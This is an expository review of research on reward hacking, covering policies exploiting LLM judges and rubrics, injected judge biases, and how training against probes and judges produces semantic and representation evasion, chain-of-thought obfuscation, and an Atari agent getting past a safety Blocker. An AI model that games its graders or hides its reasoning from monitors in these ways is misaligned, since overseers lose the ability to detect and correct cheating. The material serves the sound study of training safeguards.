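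They also tested what happens when a developer patches a flaw. In two runs, they blocked the pattern the judge accepted most often, and the policy still exploited the same pattern it had exploited without the patch. In two others, they blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first. The policy moved to a different pattern, and the patches delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of these four runs, while the acceptance rate predicted it in none.

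### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

The policy exploited a judge in 12 runs, all on hard problems, which it initially solved about 17% of the time. It did not do so in any of the 12 runs on easy problems, which it solved 76% of the time, although some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4. The judges accepted 14.7% of cheating answers on each set, so they were no more lenient on hard problems.

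The difference comes from GRPO, which scores each answer relative to the other answers in its group. If the judge accepts a fraction q of the answers in a group of eight, the advantage of an accepted answer, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, is:

√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

Early in training, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted about 21% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones. At those rates, an accepted answer has an advantage of about 1.8 on a hard problem and 0.7 on an easy one. The advantage is larger on hard problems because a successful cheat may be the only rewarded answer in its group, whereas on easy problems several honest answers are rewarded too.

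A cheating pattern also has to earn more than the group's average. If a judge accepts 61% of appeals to authority, they earn much more than the average answer to a hard problem but slightly less than the average answer to an easy one, so training should on balance discourage them on easy problems. When the score included this comparison, an exploited pattern outranked an unexploited one 99.3% of the time, mainly because patterns on easy problems no longer ranked high.

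Difficulty may not be the only cause, because the hard and easy sets also came from different mixtures of sources, and the researchers did not train on sets drawn from a single source. Still, the difference in early acceptance rates persisted among problems from the same source. If the mechanism is right, it is inconvenient for developers, who choose hard problems because the policy can learn the most from them.

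### Why later takeovers escape the prediction

Exposure is measured before training, and training soon changes the policy. In a second run with appeals to authority and empty proofs, the policy began exploiting the appeals at step 50 and the empty proofs at step 70. By step 300, the empty proofs had replaced the appeals, although their exposure before training was only 0.89, well below that of any pattern that had taken hold first.

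Empty proofs overtook appeals to authority because training rewarded each answer relative to its group's average. At the start, the judge accepted about a fifth of all answers, so both patterns beat the average, and appeals collected rewards faster because they were more common. Once appeals filled most groups, the average approached their acceptance rate of 61%. An appeal then had little advantage over the rest of its group, while an empty proof, which the judge accepted 90% of the time, still had a large one.

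A second pattern can replace the first only if the policy still produces it. In the first run with these two patterns, the empty proofs disappeared from the policy's answers before training could reinforce them, and the appeals remained dominant. In all six runs where the policy exploited a second pattern, the judge accepted that pattern more often than the first. The acceptance rate may therefore be better at predicting which pattern a long run ends with than which one the policy exploits first, and developers would need to measure exposure again as the policy changes.

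### Policies that nobody seeded

The experiment's main limit is that the policies without planted patterns did not exploit the judge within 300 steps. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original policy matched any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times lower than that of any pattern exploited first. If the timing formula held so far outside its tested range, exploitation would take more than 10,000 steps. The results therefore show which known flaw a policy exploits when it already tends to cheat, not how that tendency arises. Larger policies may also find patterns that the detectors do not recognize.

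The judges differ in how many such flaws they have. One newer judge, with 35 billion parameters, accepted essentially only one of the 14 test examples, but accepted that one on 85% of problems. A still newer 27-billion-parameter model accepted no example on more than 1.5% of problems. The researchers did not train against it because even the highest measured production rates would have given too little exposure.

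A policy can find a judge's flaw without any planted behaviour when the judge wrongly rewards something the policy already does often. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics against judges that saw the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. The judges accepted fluent solutions that contained mistakes. The smaller policy initially got 67% of the problems wrong, so training had plenty of wrong solutions to select from.

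A 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 57% of the smaller policy's test answers at the start of training and 91% after 150 steps, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. A 1-billion-parameter judge from another model family accepted practically everything by the end, when only 2% of the answers were correct. A control run that rewarded correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by about 5 percentage points but did not detectably improve the smaller one. The smaller policy's failure to improve under the judges therefore can't be attributed to their flaws, but the control result doesn't explain why accuracy fell under the judges.

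Within one model family, larger judges accepted fewer wrong answers. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of correct answers. Between training steps 101 and 150, judges from this family with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters accepted 99%, 86% and 47% of the smaller policy's wrong answers. Size alone was not enough, though, as two judges from other families that were about as large as the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 76% and 89%.

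Wang's results give little support to some researchers' suggestion that the gap between the policy's ability and the judge's determines how fast exploitation proceeds. If it did, a 3-billion-parameter judge paired with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy should resist exploitation at least as long as a 7-billion-parameter judge paired with a 1.5-billion-parameter one, because its lead over its policy is larger. Yet its policy reached the halfway mark on Wang's measure of exploitation about 3.5 times sooner. With only 12 combinations of policy and judge, Wang could not statistically separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's own quality. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well, so the experiment provides little evidence about policies that far outperform their judges.

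Agents that use tools can also exploit flaws that nobody planted in the judge. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent learned during reinforcement learning to fool the language model judge inside the verifier, and that adding a check on the style of the agent's outputs stopped this.

Training does not always amplify a flaw that a policy already encounters. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied programming tasks where the reward came from a fixed set of tests instead of a judge. Each task had about three tests on average, and these passed some wrong programs. Before training, Zhang sampled programs from the starting model and counted how many passed these tests but failed a much larger set. This check took little compute and gave a good ranking of the tasks on which training would later reward failing programs (rank correlation 0.80).

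But over 400 steps, the share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set stayed flat in two model families and fell in the third. The untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. In the main family, the model trained on the weaker tests finished only 0.2 percentage points behind one trained on the larger set. About half of the rewarded programs that failed the larger set were wrong, and the rest failed because of faults in the tests.

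The contrast with the cheating patterns may come from how widely each flaw applies. A wrong program that passes one task's tests usually does not help on the next task, whereas a judge that accepts empty proofs may accept them on most problems, and each reward makes the policy more likely to write them on all problems. Zhang did not test this explanation, and the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

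### Weak and strong judges with rubrics

Many questions, such as how to manage a chronic illness, have no reference answer. For these, developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria weighted by importance. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models graded the same answers but did not influence training. On the untrained policy's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

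Their exploitation rate measures how much of the policy's apparent progress the panel rejects. Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria that the judge now marked as met but had not at the previous check. Then they computed:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because a criterion counts as rejected only if all three panel members reject it.

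| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

Before training, the weak judge gave credit that the panel's majority rejected in only 10% of its decisions on medical answers, so these rates would have been hard to predict from its average error.

The rate can rise because wrong credits become more common or because correct ones become rarer, and there is evidence that real progress slowed. In the medical run with the weak judge, the reward computed from the panel's grades rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's reward kept climbing. The policy still improved considerably by the panel's standards, and a developer who stopped at the right time would have kept most of that gain.

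Finding the right time usually requires the expensive panel, but Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no external judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. A shrinking difference suggests that the policy has learned to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward.

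The weak judge gave about seven times as many of these wrong credits as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes. They gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. Each kind made up roughly a third of the errors, and the proportions barely changed during training. This looks different from the mathematics runs, where one pattern became dominant. An ordinary policy routinely writes answers that partly meet a criterion, so it can earn rewards for them without a single trick having to spread first.

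The panel is an imperfect standard. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, the strong judge matched the experts about as well as individual panel members did, so some of the credits it gave and the panel rejected may be defensible. The weak judge matched the experts less well, so the comparison between the two judges is better supported than the exact rates.

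Mahmoud and colleagues also repeated the medical run with the weak judge for policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. At all three sizes, the exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Larger policies earned higher rewards from the panel, so they gave better answers, but about the same share of their newly credited progress was wrong. This agrees with Gao, Schulman and Hilton's comparison of two policy sizes and does not support the idea that larger policies always exploit a judge more. However, each configuration was trained only once, and all three policies belonged to the same family.

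### When the rubric is incomplete

Even a judge that applied a rubric perfectly would reward bad answers if the rubric left out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare a policy's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4%.

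The trained policy's answers gained about 1.1 points for completeness on a seven-point scale, but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness. Their overall rating fell by 1.0, and their average length nearly tripled.

The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other unwanted content. It is much easier to list what a good medical answer should mention than every way it could mislead someone. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the policy met rose from 28% to 43%, while its score on the avoidance criteria fell slightly. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not retrain the policy with a rebalanced rubric to see whether the problem disappeared.

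The comparison without a rubric also applied particular standards, since its judges had instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer over a long list with several errors. A patient who wanted thorough advice might give completeness more weight. But the drop in factual correctness would be hard to defend whatever one thinks medical advice is for.

Training under a better judge instead of the weak one reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.3 points to about 1.0 in medicine, and from 1.7 to 0.3 in science, according to one member of the panel. The remaining loss resembles the case of the file agent that exposes a tax return when its critic checks only for deletion.

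The choice of benchmark can hide this loss. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the policy trained with the strong judge improved from 0.21 to 0.32 and kept nearly all of that gain. But about three-quarters of the weight in those rubrics is also for including something. When the panel judged HealthBench answers without the rubrics, it rated the trained policy slightly below the original overall.

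### Biases injected into the judge

In ordinary training, a judge has many biases at once, and nobody knows exactly when a policy starts exploiting one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL that adds a known bias to the judge. Lyu and colleagues instead planted cheating in the policy and left the judges' flaws unchanged.

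CHERRL calculates the reward as:

reward = ordinary judge's score + αb.

A second judge sets b to 1 when an answer contains a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise, and α sets the size of the bonus. The researchers use the ordinary score as the measure of quality, so they can see when the total keeps rising but quality doesn't. They tested four features: particular words, expressions of blessing, self-praise and a fixed output format. For each feature, they trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on instruction-following and on health questions, with α set to 0.5.

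The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were the blessings in instruction-following and the fixed format in health answers. The researchers suspect that the policy rarely produced those features there, which fits the exposure account, in which a bonus has no effect on a behaviour that never occurs.

In the other six, exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. The researchers compared these times with how closely each feature was associated with good answers in the first 60 steps, measured by an odds ratio. The ratio is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, and below 1 if less common.

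| Task | Injected preference | Odds ratio | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instruction-following | Fixed format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Instruction-following | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |

Within each task, a lower odds ratio went with a later start, plausibly because training on quality makes a feature more common if good answers often have it, even before the bonus has much influence. If good answers tend to lack the feature, the bonus has to work against the rest of the reward. Six runs are too few to establish this, and the odds ratio does not measure how often the policy produces a feature to begin with, which mattered a lot in the exposure experiments.

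How fast a bias spreads after its discovery seems to depend on how easily the policy can produce the favored feature. Most of the features spread within 100 steps, but the fixed format spread slowly. When asked to produce each feature, the untrained policy succeeded at least 95% of the time with the other three but only 66% of the time with the format. A larger bonus made exploitation start sooner but did not make the format spread faster. The format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whether α was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

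The injected biases also lowered the policy's scores after training. On an instruction-following benchmark, training with the ordinary judge raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with a biased judge lowered it to between 23.7 and 27.3. In health, the score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 with the ordinary judge. With a biased judge, it ended between 36.1 and 44.4, and two of the three policies that exploited their judge still scored higher than before training. Improvement over the starting model is therefore weak evidence that a policy has not exploited its judge.

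To test whether someone could detect the problem without knowing the bias, the researchers gave the training logs to a language model agent that compared early answers with later ones. It found exploitation in all six runs and usually placed the start close to the reference step. Two simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six. A kind phrase or some self-praise can look harmless in a single answer, and the change is visible only by comparison with the policy's earlier answers.

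## What happens when a monitor's verdict becomes a training penalty

Penalizing every answer that a monitor flags may teach the policy to stop cheating, or to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Wong and colleagues did 670 training runs to study which of these a policy learns and how the penalty's design affects this.

### Three tasks with a loophole

Most of the runs used a programming task in which a program earned a reward of 3.0 for passing its tests and 0.5 for compiling. The policy could pass the tests without solving the problem by replacing the function that ran them with its own version.

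In a medical task, patients asked questions and suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The policy received a reward of 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who was wrong. In the third task, the policy wrote one-paragraph biographies, and its reward combined the number of factual claims, the share that were true and the quality of the writing. Doubling the weight on the number of claims was enough to make the policy invent facts.

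Unlike Lyu and colleagues, Wong and colleagues did not have to plant cheating in their policy. Without a monitor, all ten of their runs on the standard programming problems ended in cheating. The policy was Qwen3-4B, which answered without writing reasoning first. They ran every condition with ten random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems. Runs lasted 400 steps, or 200 for biographies, with 256 answers per step. A programming run counted as cheating if answers that exploited the loophole outnumbered correct ones, or if the share of correct answers fell below half its starting level.

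The probe for the programming task was a deception detector that read activations from the policy being trained, whereas many earlier experiments applied probes to a frozen copy. The judge was Qwen3-235B, and its instructions did not mention the loophole. On a test set of honest and cheating programs, the probe caught 51% of the cheating programs and wrongly flagged about 10% of the honest ones. The judge caught 67% and wrongly flagged 3.5%.

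The standard penalty was 3.0, the same as the reward for a correct program. With either monitor, most runs still ended in cheating. Policies trained with the judge finished slightly better at programming than the untrained model, and those trained with the probe slightly worse. Both were much worse at programming than policies trained without the loophole.

### Two ways past a probe

Wong and colleagues distinguish two ways a policy can get past a probe. In semantic evasion, the policy writes answers that the probe would have misjudged even before training. In representation evasion, it changes its internal activations so that the probe gives the same text a lower score.

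To tell them apart, the researchers also fed the trained policy's answers through the original model and applied the probe to both sets of activations. Suppose a cheating program scores 0.7 on the original model's activations and 0.4 on the trained policy's. The probe's threshold was 0.48, so it would flag the program on the original model's activations but miss it on the trained policy's. The difference of −0.3 is called representation drift. If the program had scored 0.4 on both, its text alone would have been enough to get past the probe.

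In every run with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first, and representation drift appeared only after cheating had become the policy's dominant behaviour. Someone who examined only the final model would find the drift and might wrongly conclude that the cheating began with it.

The drift is somewhat surprising, because the penalty identifies which answers scored badly but doesn't specify how to change the activations. According to Wong and colleagues, earlier work by Taufeeque and others (2026) found representation evasion when training optimized directly against the probe, through the loss function, but did not find that ordinary penalties were enough to cause it. In the new runs, ordinary penalties were enough. The drift was concentrated at the layer the probe read, the 22nd of 36, with some at layer 18 and none at layer 9. Later layers drifted slightly in the opposite direction.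 A probe on a distant layer might therefore still be useful as a check if it is kept out of the reward, although the experiment penalized only one layer at a time.

A policy's activations can also drift without any cheating. In one run, a probe with a low threshold at first flagged about 60% of answers, all of them false alarms. The policy never started cheating, but its activations drifted until the probe flagged almost nothing. When tested on cheating programs from other runs, the probe now caught 48% of them, down from 89%. Without that test, the run would have looked like a success, because the policy behaved well and the false alarms had all but stopped.

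The researchers also trained a probe on the cheating itself, using answers from three unmonitored runs. When they used it as a penalty, it suppressed cheating in repeats of those three runs and in seven runs with new seeds. The repeats showed no drift. The runs with new seeds drifted by −0.32 on average, similar to the −0.24 measured with the ordinary probe, even though they differed from the repeats in little except the order of the problems. A probe that prevents representation evasion may therefore need data from nearly the same training run, and few developers of large models could afford to do each run twice.

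### What changed in the answers that reached the judge

The judge receives only text, so the policy has to change what it writes. To find out what changed, the researchers had a language model agent propose features that distinguished the answers, then measured how often each feature appeared in cheating programs with and without the judge.

The share of cheats followed by a section of explanation rose from 5% without the judge to 29% with it, but the judge was only barely less accurate on these (r = −0.03). The drop in comments admitting that the code was broken, incomplete or inefficient may matter more. These appeared in 42% of cheating programs without a monitor and 6% with the judge, and the judge was better at catching cheats that contained them (r = 0.17, the strongest of the reported correlations). The penalty seems to have been better at removing admissions than at removing cheating.

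Other changes moved the policy toward cheats that the judge caught more often. For example, it introduced 37% of its cheating programs with a sentence or two of prose, up from 20%. Answers within a run also resemble one another, so the correlations are less certain than they look. These features give some idea of how cheats got past the judge, but they account for only a small part of its errors.

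### Random errors and patterned errors

The most informative comparison used simulated monitors, made by taking the correct label for every answer and flipping a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the labels. Nobody could build such monitors outside an experiment. The 90% and 70% accurate versions matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing cheating and at preserving what the policy learned about programming.

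Wong and colleagues attribute this to the errors having no pattern, so there is no particular kind of missed cheat for training to reinforce.

They also compare the rewards that a policy can expect from cheating and from honest attempts under the 90% monitor. A cheat earns 3.5 and pays the penalty nine times out of ten. The policy solved about 35% of the problems honestly at the point where cheating typically took over. That gives:

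cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8

trying: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

The paper describes the last deduction as the penalty on the 10% of correct attempts that the monitor wrongly flags, but that would leave about 1.45. The stated 1.25 follows only if the monitor penalizes 10% of all honest attempts, right or wrong, as would happen if its labels were flipped at random. Under either calculation, trying earns more reward than cheating.

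The same calculation can be applied to the other monitors, using the real ones' error rates on the test programs:

| Monitor | Cheats flagged | Honest answers flagged | Expected reward for cheating | Expected reward for trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
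| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

With both real monitors, cheating earned at least as much reward as trying to solve the task, even before the policy had learned to evade anything. The judge was 86% accurate on the test programs, but largely because it rarely flagged honest answers. The 90% monitor also caught far more cheats, so its success is weak evidence about patterns.

The 70% monitor is a fairer test. It gave the policy a much stronger incentive to cheat than the judge did, so it should have done worse, but it did at least as well. This supports the view that predictable errors are more harmful than random ones. A tie would be weaker evidence, because most runs cheated under the real monitors anyway, which left little room for the 70% monitor to do worse.

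The figures also depend on how good the policy is at its task. Under the 90% monitor, trying yields more reward once the policy can solve more than 20% of the problems. Under the 70% monitor, it would have to solve more than 60%.

### How strong the penalty has to be

Without a monitor, cheating earns 3.5 and trying earns about 1.55, a difference of 1.95. If a monitor flags a fraction t of cheats and a fraction f of honest answers, trying becomes the better choice when the penalty exceeds:

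1.95 / (t − f).

The penalty had to exceed about 3.1 for the judge and 4.7 for the probe, so the standard penalty of 3.0 was too small for both. Doubling it should have been enough, provided the monitors' error rates stayed the same. But a larger penalty also increases the reward the policy can gain by changing those error rates.

Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty and the monitor's threshold, and measured monitor reward dominance, which is the size of the penalty divided by the rest of the reward, averaged over the first 20 steps. When dominance was higher, fewer runs ended in cheating or collapse (r = −0.65), but the policy's activations drifted further from the probe (r = −0.24). The second correlation is weak, though it agrees with Gupta and Jenner's (2025) finding, as Wong and colleagues describe it, that models shift their representations when a probe supplies most of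 the reward.

Penalties did not reduce cheating when they were half the standard size or when the monitor rarely fired. Cheating still brought a net gain in reward after the occasional penalty, so the policy did not need to evade the monitor.

When the penalty was strong, some policies stopped trying to do the task. With a penalty proportional to the probe's score and double the usual weight, 40% of runs collapsed into answers that were almost all wrong. The average penalty was then nearly as large as the reward for a correct program, so differences in reward between answers came mostly from the monitor's score. When most answers in a GRPO group are penalized, a trivial program that the probe does not flag scores above the group's average, and training makes such programs more common. In the runs that collapsed against probes, activations drifted by an average of −0.62, far more than in ordinary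 cheating runs. Overall, only 12 of the 670 runs collapsed, two of them for a different reason.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) also shows that whether a model learns honesty or evasion depends on how often the detector catches its lies. The detector selects which of the model's answers go to expensive labellers. They mark detected lies down heavily, but an undetected lie scores higher than the truthful answer, so every miss teaches the model to lie. Models trained with GRPO lied much more often as the detector caught fewer lies. With another training method, the increase was modest and lying remained far less common, so the result depends on the algorithm as well as the detector.

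According to Wong and colleagues' summary, Taufeeque and others also found that training against a deception probe could produce either honesty or obfuscation aimed at the monitor. A penalty can therefore work as intended, but both outcomes would produce a low rate of flags, so the developer needs evidence that the monitor still catches violations in the trained policy's answers.

### Proportional penalties, thresholds and dropped answers

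The form of the penalty matters as well as its size. Under a proportional penalty, the policy loses reward for every increase in the monitor's score, so lowering the score a little raises the reward even for an honest answer. Under a threshold penalty, the policy loses reward only when the score crosses the threshold. A developer can also drop flagged answers instead of penalizing them, which excludes them from both the group's average reward and the policy update. Wong and colleagues call this screening.

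Screening with the probe eliminated representation drift. This makes sense, because an answer that scores below the threshold stays in the training data but earns no extra reward. The policy still learned to cheat through semantic evasion. A cheat that the probe misses keeps its full reward of 3.5, and no penalized cheats remain to discourage cheating. Screening with the judge brought no benefit.

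Four of ten runs still ended in cheating even when the researchers used correct labels to drop every cheat from the training data. An answer counted as a cheat only if the program replaced the tests and failed to solve the problem. Programs that replaced the tests and also solved the problem therefore stayed in the data with full reward. Programs that tried to replace the tests and failed stayed in too. Training on these answers reinforced the habit of replacing tests, and nothing discouraged it because the full cheats were gone from the data.

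The suggested remedy is to screen with a low threshold, which removes many of the near misses as well. It also removes many honest answers, but this only reduces the training data, whereas a penalty would punish good work. The threshold cannot be too low, because heavy screening leaves some groups with too few answers to learn from.

### Judges that took no part in training

Training with a stronger judge worked better, but tests before training would not have shown which judge was stronger. In those tests, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3-235B both caught 67% of cheating programs and wrongly flagged about 4% of honest ones. After training, the policy solved 19.4% of held-out problems with GLM 5.1 as the judge and 12.7% with Qwen3-235B. Across the four judges, the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training, and fewer of the runs that used them ended in cheating. Letting the judge reason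 before giving its score improved Qwen3-235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

When a policy has learned to evade one judge, a different judge may miss the evasion too. In three runs where the policy had trained against Qwen3-235B, Wong and colleagues found that this judge's accuracy had fallen by 43%. Accuracy also fell for three judges that had played no part in the training, by 34% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33% for Kimi K2.5 and 30% for GLM 5.1.

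Even without any evasion, a judge that is better at clearing honest answers than at catching cheats will look less accurate once most answers are cheats. This explains little of the decline here, because before training Kimi K2.5 cleared 95% of honest programs and caught 87% of cheats, and DeepSeek V4 Flash cleared 89% and caught 84%. The policy evidently learned to write cheats that are hard for language models in general to recognize. With three runs, the confidence intervals are wide (14% to 51% for Kimi K2.5), and the researchers suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might do better. In any case, a second language model is a much less independent check than its separate developer and training would suggest.

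### Easier problems and better-designed monitors

Even without a monitor, replacing the standard programming problems with easier ones reduced the share of runs that ended in cheating from 100% to 60%, and cheating took hold about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the easy runs made almost no difference, so the easier problems had not just delayed cheating. Lyu and colleagues also saw exploitation only on hard problems, probably for the same reason.

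Wong and colleagues then applied their combined findings to the other two tasks. They used easier problems, lower thresholds, and a more capable judge, and they used the probe for screening instead of penalties.

In the medical task, the original probe did not reduce agreement with wrong diagnoses. The improved probe reduced it by 22.4 percentage points compared with no monitor, to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. Medical performance fell by 1.2 points. The improved judge reduced agreement by 23.2 points with no loss of performance.

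On the test answers, the improved medical probe caught 75% of cheats but wrongly flagged 48% of honest answers. The original caught only 18% of cheats and wrongly flagged 10% of honest answers. Both are poor classifiers by the usual standards, but the improved version worked because false alarms do little harm in screening.

The biographies show where this approach runs out. The table gives the policy's average scores for the amount of detail and for the share of claims that were true:

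| Training | Detail | Share of claims true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Without the loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Loophole, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Loophole, improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Loophole, improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 |

The judge reduced the rate of cheating biographies by 86.2 points and kept invented facts from building up in the biographies, but the policy still wrote fewer true claims than one trained on a sound reward. The probe reduced the rate by only 9 points. It had caught 68% of the cheating biographies in the test set, but caught only about 30% of those the policy wrote as it began to cheat. Screening and easier problems, which helped elsewhere, made the probe's results slightly worse here.

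In all three tasks, the researchers knew the loophole and could label every answer, and they used the test answers to set most of the thresholds. A developer who doesn't know what the policy will exploit could not calibrate a monitor this well. The experiments also cover only one model, with 4 billion parameters, and larger policies may find subtler ways past a monitor.

### Penalizing the chain of thought

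Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that developers call the chain of thought. This text is useful to monitor because the model sometimes states plainly in it that it intends to cheat. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that the chain of thought may reveal intentions that training explicitly rewards the model for keeping out of its final answers.

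Penalizing such statements can fail to stop the cheating and lead the model to obscure its reasoning instead. Baker and others (2025), in work that Wong and colleagues cite as their starting point, found this with penalties based on the chain of thought. A policy can usually leave an intention unstated without changing what it does, so it loses much less reward by hiding the intention than by giving up a cheat that works. Admissions also disappeared from cheating programs under the judge. This may be a small example of the same effect, although those admissions were part of the answer rather than the chain of thought.

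For this reason, OpenAI's training guidelines, published on 29 September 2026, call for hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders during reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Graders should still penalize attempts to exploit the training environment. The penalty therefore applies to what the model does, and a monitor that does not affect the reward can still read the reasoning.

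The rule has proved hard to follow in practice. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally scored the chains of thought of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability (how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour) but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects monitorability to decline under enough pressure and kept its policy. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside review from Redwood Research, mostly supports the analysis. These incidents need not conflict with the findings of Baker and others. If the accidental scores made up only a small part of the reward, or rarely penalized stated intentions, the models would have gained little by hiding their intentions.

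It is less certain whether hiding the reasoning from graders is enough. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at the scale used for frontier models at the time did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. But Wong and colleagues cite work by Drori and others (2026) showing that training against a monitor that sees only outputs can also lead a model to obscure its chain of thought. This is plausible because the same network writes both, so an update that makes the output less revealing may do the same to the reasoning.

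OpenAI now tests for such changes during training as well as before deployment, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, a finding quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This gives some reason for concern, but comparing two finished models cannot establish whether pressure from graders caused the difference or whether the newer model is simply more capable.

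## How agents learn when their actions can be blocked

When a filter replaces an agent's action, the agent doesn't see what that action would have led to, and it receives the reward for the replacement instead. What it learns depends on the filter's errors and on details of the learning algorithm unrelated to safety.

### The Blocker in three Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to learn a game without causing any catastrophes, even in training. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker took over for the next 12 to 24 hours, with the game at normal speed. The researchers set its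 threshold low, accepting false alarms to miss as few catastrophes as possible.

Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers chose outcomes to treat as catastrophes. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle into a zone at the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own barriers. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases the player, it must not lose a life on the first level. An agent can avoid these outcomes at the last moment, so the person overseeing it didn't need to be good at the game. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

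With the Blocker, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents that had played no part in its training. One used a different learning algorithm, and another had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped every attempt by these agents to enter the zone, and they still mastered the game.

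The Blocker was less successful in Road Runner. With an early version, deaths were rare for 16 million frames, then rose almost to the rate of an agent without oversight. The agent had found a situation that the Blocker misclassified, probably because the situation looked unlike the Blocker's training frames. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of 20,000 training frames, then retrained the Blocker. Without oversight, the agent died 0.005 times per frame. Retraining cut the rate with the Blocker from 0.002 to 0.0001, which was still far from the goal of zero.

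### Why the Road Runner agent got through

The forbidden zone in Pong is always in the same place, and the Blocker learned to recognize it from about 120 labelled catastrophes. Deaths in Road Runner are more varied.

The Road Runner agent could also gain points by dying at the right moment. It would then repeat part of the first level, where it could score more than on the second, which takes a long time to master. When the Blocker missed such a death, the agent received the extra points, and training reinforced whatever had led to it. Ordinary Pong gives no reward for entering the forbidden zone. The agent that had a habit of heading there had learned it in a modified version of the game that did reward it. The Pong result therefore shows that the Blocker could stop many direct attempts, but it is weaker evidence about an agent that is rewarded for every gap it finds.

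The early part of the Road Runner run supports this explanation. The death rate spiked a few times before frame 16 million, so the Blocker was already missing some deaths. But the agent's reward fell during those spikes, and the death rate came back down. The agent began dying regularly only when a missed death brought more reward. The low death rate until then was poor evidence that the Blocker was reliable, because it mostly reflected the agent's not yet having found an error that raised its reward. The same doubt applies to the retrained Blocker, especially since agents had defeated an even earlier version in other ways.

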